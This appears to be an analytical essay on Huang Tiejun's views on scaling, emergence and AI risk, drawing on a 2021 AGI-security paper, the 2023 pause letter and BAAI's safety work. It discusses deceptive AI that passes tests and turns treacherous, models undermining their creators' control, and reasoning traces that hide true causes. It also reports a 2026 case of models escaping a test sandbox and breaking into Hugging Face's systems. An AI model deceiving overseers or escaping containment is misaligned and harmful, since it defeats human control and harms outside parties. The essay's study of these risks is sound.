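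Emu3.5 also doesn't fully follow the route Huang described. It started from Qwen3, Alibaba's language model, so it didn't learn language and vision together from scratch. To make image generation about 20 times faster, the team adapted it to predict many visual tokens in parallel, using a form of diffusion. Huang had told the interviewer that diffusion suits image generation, a relatively narrow domain, but can't capture the deeper relations in language. His own institute found it more practical to combine diffusion with token prediction, at least for images.

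### Has scaling run out?

Huang rejected the view that scaling was reaching its limits. He said that only language data had run short and that models could still learn from scientific experiments and molecular measurements. He argued that scaling would have no end because the world is infinitely complex.

The conclusion does not follow from the complexity of the world alone. What matters is how much each further improvement costs. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, fell roughly as a power of the computing power C used to train it:

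L ∝ C⁻⁰·⁰⁵

By that formula, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing. Even if there is always more to learn, learning it might take too much computing.

Evidence from November 2026 fits Huang's forecast better than his reasoning. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, the loss before later stages such as reinforcement learning. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, shares much of Huang's outlook. He wrote that the varied techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence from one simple and rather opaque process, which is training a predictor on a very large body of data.

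*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. OpenAI said that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5 was about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the model at 0.76 among 2.1. A modest, gradual improvement in prediction can evidently accompany a large change in what a model can do, though later training also contributed.

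Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times faster. Kaplan's formula would not predict this if computing power had grown steadily, so either OpenAI scaled up abruptly or its methods improved. A LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied the accumulated research and computing power all at once. If so, the recent slope would reflect catching up and be a poor basis for predicting the next few years.

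On either reading, pretraining was still producing gains. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, showed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss had kept falling there too. But OpenAI measured its loss on its own computer code, which is much closer to language than to the molecular data Huang had in mind. The progress therefore came in the area where he thought the data had run short. The curves also plot loss against time rather than computing power, so they can't separate the effect of scale from that of better methods or data.

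They also leave out a large part of recent progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training strengthens the attempts that succeed. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and traced it to reasoning models. These models are still on Huang's route in that they write one token after another. But they learn from the results of their own attempts as well as from predicting other people's text, and Huang mentions only prediction when he explains why the route works.

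## What did his reading of large models imply for safety?

Huang worried about AGI before ChatGPT existed. He was sixth of the seven authors listed on *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, in which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined how AGI, which nobody had yet built, might go wrong. They thought Chinese researchers and companies were paying too little attention to the question.

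### The 2021 paper

Liu and colleagues traced the risk to three sources, the first of which was models that nobody can explain. If people don't know what influences a system's output, they can't check that it still pursues the goal its designers gave it. The paper's example was a medical system, not a language model, and it ran on a neurocomputer, the brain-like machine Huang wanted to build. Doctors could estimate the system's reliability from its past results, but they could not tell whether noise had affected a particular diagnosis.

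Unreliable algorithms and hardware were another source of risk. A European rocket failed because its software produced a number too large for the hardware to hold, and a false assumption in trading software contributed to a crash on Wall Street. These are ordinary engineering failures, though they would be worse in a system that ran more of the economy.

The last source was "uncontrollable autonomous consciousness", meaning a machine that redesigns itself faster than people can follow and may stop taking orders. Logogram suggests that "consciousness" here covers what English-speaking researchers call situational awareness (a system's knowledge of its own circumstances) and scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals). The argument is stronger on that reading, because a system could evade control whether or not it had any experiences.

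The paper proposed assessing the risk by capability, motivation and behaviour. For capability, it used Hans Moravec's picture of human skills as a landscape that slowly floods as computers improve. The critical point comes when the water reaches AI design. The question about motivation is whether a system that obeys while it is weak will still obey once it is stronger than people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the moment when it stops obeying a "treacherous turn".

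On behaviour, the authors reached the uncomfortable conclusion that early tests may reveal little about later reliability. Bayes' rule shows why. Let D mean that a system is deceptive and S that it is safe. After it passes a test, the odds that it is deceptive are

P(D | pass) / P(S | pass) = [P(D) / P(S)] × [P(pass | D) / P(pass | S)]

If a deceptive system can recognise the test and passes it as often as a safe one, the last ratio is 1 and the result does not help the examiner tell the two apart.

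For the research stage, Liu and colleagues wanted better theory and more interpretable models, explicit rules limiting what a system may do, a separate monitor that can interrupt it, and common standards for design, training, data and security. Once people were using AGI, its developers would also have to guard against misuse, choose its motives in advance and give it human values. Liu and colleagues knew this would be hard, since a machine told to make people smile might, for example, stimulate their facial muscles.

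The section on values is confused, as Logogram points out. It calls evolutionary algorithms a feasible way to instil values, then says that imitating the evolution of human values would be extremely difficult and that only a full emulation of the brain could do it. The last claim does give Huang's older programme a safety argument it had lacked. If human values depend on the structure of the human brain, a faithful copy might inherit them, whereas a transformer would not, though it learns from a great deal of text in which people express their values. There is no record of Huang making this comparison when he turned to large models.

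The paper ends by recommending that AGI serve people passively and not learn on its own initiative. That is hard to reconcile with the 2017 neurocomputer, which was supposed to learn by exploring its surroundings. Zhang Bo, by contrast, acknowledged the conflict. According to Logogram, he has said that people who want intelligent machines must give them some freedom and can't expect complete obedience.

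The paper also warns that if AI reaches an intelligence explosion, the default result "will inevitably be catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, quote this as a sign of Chinese concern. They set out to collect statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so the quotation shows that scientists at a leading university held this view, but not that it was common.

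### Did ChatGPT make him more urgent?

Huang spoke about risk more often after ChatGPT, but so did most people in the field. The best evidence that his concern had become more urgent is his reported signature on the open letter of March 2023. Logogram is the only source for the signature, and it has not been confirmed against the list of signatories. Some caution is reasonable, because anyone could sign online and the letter's organiser asks people to report names added in error. But the report is plausible, because Huang was still crediting the letter with influence in mid-2025.

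The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to spend that time writing shared safety protocols that outside experts would audit. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter objected to a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Its signatories presumably accepted that emergence was a reason for caution. By 2026 Huang was describing emergence mainly as the way to make intelligence.

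If he did sign, he was in a minority among people who worked on large models in China. The Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence's *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023) reports an anonymous online survey of 566 people, completed by 4 April. About 27 per cent supported the pause and another 6 per cent wanted to pause all large-model research, while 31 per cent were opposed and 30 per cent thought a pause would not work. Among those working on large models, 46 per cent were opposed, but 81 per cent wanted a mandatory ethics and safety framework for every large model used in public-facing services. The sample was not random, so the exact percentages matter less than the general finding that many people building these systems would accept rules but not a pause.

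Huang sounded closer to that position in June 2023. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Regulation Needs Global Commitment* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI's unpredictability is a big challenge, but "that doesn't mean people can't manage AI." He said that people are also "unpredictable intelligent systems", and that societies govern them with ethics, laws and regulations.

He was right that control does not always require prediction. A court doesn't need a theory of the brain. But punishment deters someone from a crime only if

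p × F > g

where g is what they would gain, F is the penalty and p is the chance of being caught. It isn't clear what F would be for a program that exists in thousands of copies, and a system that can hide what it is doing lowers p. Human offenders are also mostly weak and act separately, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaws.

The 2021 paper that Huang co-wrote covers part of this problem. It says that supervising AGI differs from supervising a human agent because the machine can adapt its strategy using far greater knowledge and analytical power. The analogy works better for the companies that build AI. They have money to lose and directors a court can summon, so the law can influence them even if it can't influence their models.

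### Red lines and slow risks

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, lists Huang as a signatory of the statement from its Beijing meeting on 10–11 March 2024. The statement called for a ban on developing AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Wasil and Durgin quote its warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

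He is not listed as a signatory of the Venice statement that September, which called for emergency agreements between countries and more funding for safety. His absence probably doesn't mean he had changed his mind. BAAI's director, Wang Zhongyuan, and its founding chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, signed both statements.

Seven weeks after the Beijing meeting, Huang defended hallucination in Ningbo as something an intelligence stronger than ours would need. The two positions are compatible in principle, since the red lines prohibit particular abilities, not intelligence itself. In practice, it is difficult to see how a machine could greatly exceed people in every respect and still be unable to deceive them or break into a computer. Its builders would have to ensure that it never used those abilities, but the statement prohibits it from having them at all.

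Logogram also reports, without giving a date, that Huang distinguished sudden risks from slow ones. The danger of the first atomic bomb was obvious at once, while the pollution caused by chemical fertiliser was gradual and hard to measure. Huang counted the flood of poor-quality text from language models among the slow risks. This is a useful warning about public attention, because slow harms don't produce a single disaster that makes governments act.

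The loss of control described in 2021 fits neither case well. A system that behaves until it is strong enough to misbehave would not cause steadily rising, measurable harm as pollution does. It might then cause a shock like the bomb's, but the comparison assumes that people can still respond afterward, as they could in 1945.

Huang also called for people to invest as much in responding to risk as they put into their "passion" for development, though he doubted that this was achievable. Taken literally, his proposal would put half of all spending into safety. Participants in the first of the international dialogues, held near Oxford in October 2023, asked leading developers for at least a third of their AI research budgets, according to the text published by 清华AIR, Zhang Yaqin's institute. But Huang was speaking of enthusiasm at least as much as money, and he didn't specify a budget.

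### The spear and the shield

In a mid-2025 interview that Logogram describes, Huang said OpenAI had still not released GPT-5 because of the 2023 letter. This is implausible, as Logogram says, because OpenAI had released several major models in the meantime, including o1, and there were signs that it was saving the name GPT-5 for a model that would not disappoint.

In the same interview, Huang said the right response to risk was to speed up defences rather than slow down capabilities. He argued that people should build a stronger shield, not blunt a spear because it is too sharp. The image comes naturally in Chinese, where the word for "contradiction" combines the characters for spear and shield.

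The letter's wording makes it easier to reconcile this view with support for a pause. The letter does not seek "a pause on AI development in general", and the Future of Life Institute's answers to common questions add that the request would affect only the very few developers able to train models larger than GPT-4. Six months spent writing safety protocols could reasonably count as time for making shields.

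A simple model shows what a pause would add. Suppose capabilities are ahead of defences by a gap G, capabilities advance at speed c and defences at speed d. The gap then changes at the rate

dG/dt = c − d

Suppose defences trail capabilities by one year of capability progress. If capabilities advance at a rate of c = 1 and defences at d = 1.5, the gap closes in two years. A six-month pause in capability progress at the start, when c = 0, would cut that to one year, including the pause. So if defences already advance faster than capabilities, Huang's approach can work without a pause, though a pause would shorten the dangerous period. If defences advance more slowly, the gap keeps growing, and building shields at the current pace is not enough.

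Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has proposed a "45-degree law" under which safety and capability advance equally. In this model that means d = c, which keeps an existing gap from widening but does not close it.

The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, a condition that Huang's later view leaves out. Under that rule, development has to wait if the safeguards aren't ready. What Huang said in 2025 is consistent with supporting one six-month pause, but not with accepting the letter's general principle. Logogram found no sign that he had withdrawn his support for the pause, so he may not have reconciled the two positions.

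The spear metaphor fits criminals who use AI against a bank, which can strengthen its defences. It fits less well when the danger is that a model will act against its own developers, because nobody is wielding the spear and much of the protection has to come from how they make the model.

### Can explanation wait?

The 2021 paper, which Huang co-wrote, treats unexplained models as a source of danger. Yet in early 2026 he argued, as he had since 2017, that understanding need not come before building. The two views are therefore a lasting tension in his thinking rather than a change of mind.

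The two can fit together if developers build a system, explain it, and only then let people depend on it. The 2021 paper includes interpretability among the tasks of the research stage, which suggests something like this order. Companies instead released large models to the public while their workings were still largely obscure.

Huang still has a good defence. A machine has to exist before researchers can explain it, and an artificial network is much easier to study than a brain, since they can record every number in it, change one and run the network again. Engineers also built steam engines before physicists worked out thermodynamics. Boilers exploded and killed thousands of people, but pressure valves, inspections and better theory gradually made them safer.

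That history depended on engineers being able to learn from accidents. Boilers and aeroplanes work the same way whether or not anyone is inspecting them, and they do not resist repair. The scientists who met in Shanghai in July 2025 for a later round of the international dialogues wrote that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Huang's order of work is riskier with such systems, because they may interfere when engineers try to study them afterwards.

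A case from July 2026 illustrates the worry. According to *人工智能安全风险凸显*, a China News Service report (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026), OpenAI admitted that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The incident shows that a test can cause harm outside the laboratory, though it does not prove that the models had a lasting wish to escape. Such an intrusion comes close to the cyberattacks that the Beijing statement was meant to rule out.

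Developers also cannot rely on a model to explain itself. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people something to check, but this reasoning can leave out what led to the answer. A developer who reads it may still not know why the model acted as it did.

Huang's comments in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's admission, were calm. He told reporters that AI had not developed consciousness in the narrow human sense but already behaved as if it were conscious, and that AI which improves itself was "feasible but not controllable" (in translation), according to 智东西. Those are close to the conditions that the 2021 paper called dangerous. Yet he opposed exaggerating the danger and thought that people and AI might coexist rationally, since AI needs electricity and people need food.

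The last argument overlooks that people need electricity too, and that farms and power stations both need land and water. Even without competition for resources, a machine could do great damage while pursuing a badly chosen goal, as the 2021 paper's example of the forced smiles shows.

*智源黄铁军* (Ren, 2026) reports that Huang made a warmer comparison at the same BAAI conference, likening humans and AI to parents and children. The 2021 paper had instead recommended that AI be a passive servant. Parents do bring up children whose minds they can't explain, but human children are born with much the same brain as their parents. Huang had once hoped to get that advantage by copying the human brain.

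### BAAI's own safety work

Logogram's sharpest criticism is that although Huang talks of stronger shields, his institute, BAAI, "has not been a major producer of AI safety and security research". Logogram contrasts it with Zhou's laboratory in Shanghai, which supports one of the largest groups of safety researchers in China.

In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) name BAAI among the Chinese organisations that have done substantial work on safety evaluations, but they add that the quality of the work is sometimes unclear. These organisations' tests range from checking for output that China considers harmful to its national image to asking whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. BAAI also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network launched in February 2025 as China's counterpart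 to other countries' safety institutes. The association mainly represents China abroad and does not appear to test models itself.

BAAI has since produced at least one tool that fits Huang's idea of a shield. At its June 2026 conference it released an AI agent that identifies harmful proteins, according to 智东西's *智源大会连甩1个大脑3个大模型4个智能体* (2026). The agent could help catch someone trying to misuse biology, but it would do little about a model that its developers can't explain or control, which is the danger the 2021 paper put first.

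BAAI's evaluations and screening tools are real safety work, but an evaluation can find a dangerous ability without showing how to make the model safe. At the same conference, BAAI also presented new work on multimodal models, drug discovery, neuroscience, robots and chip software. Judging by its announcements, the institute was still putting far more into advancing AI capabilities than into safety.
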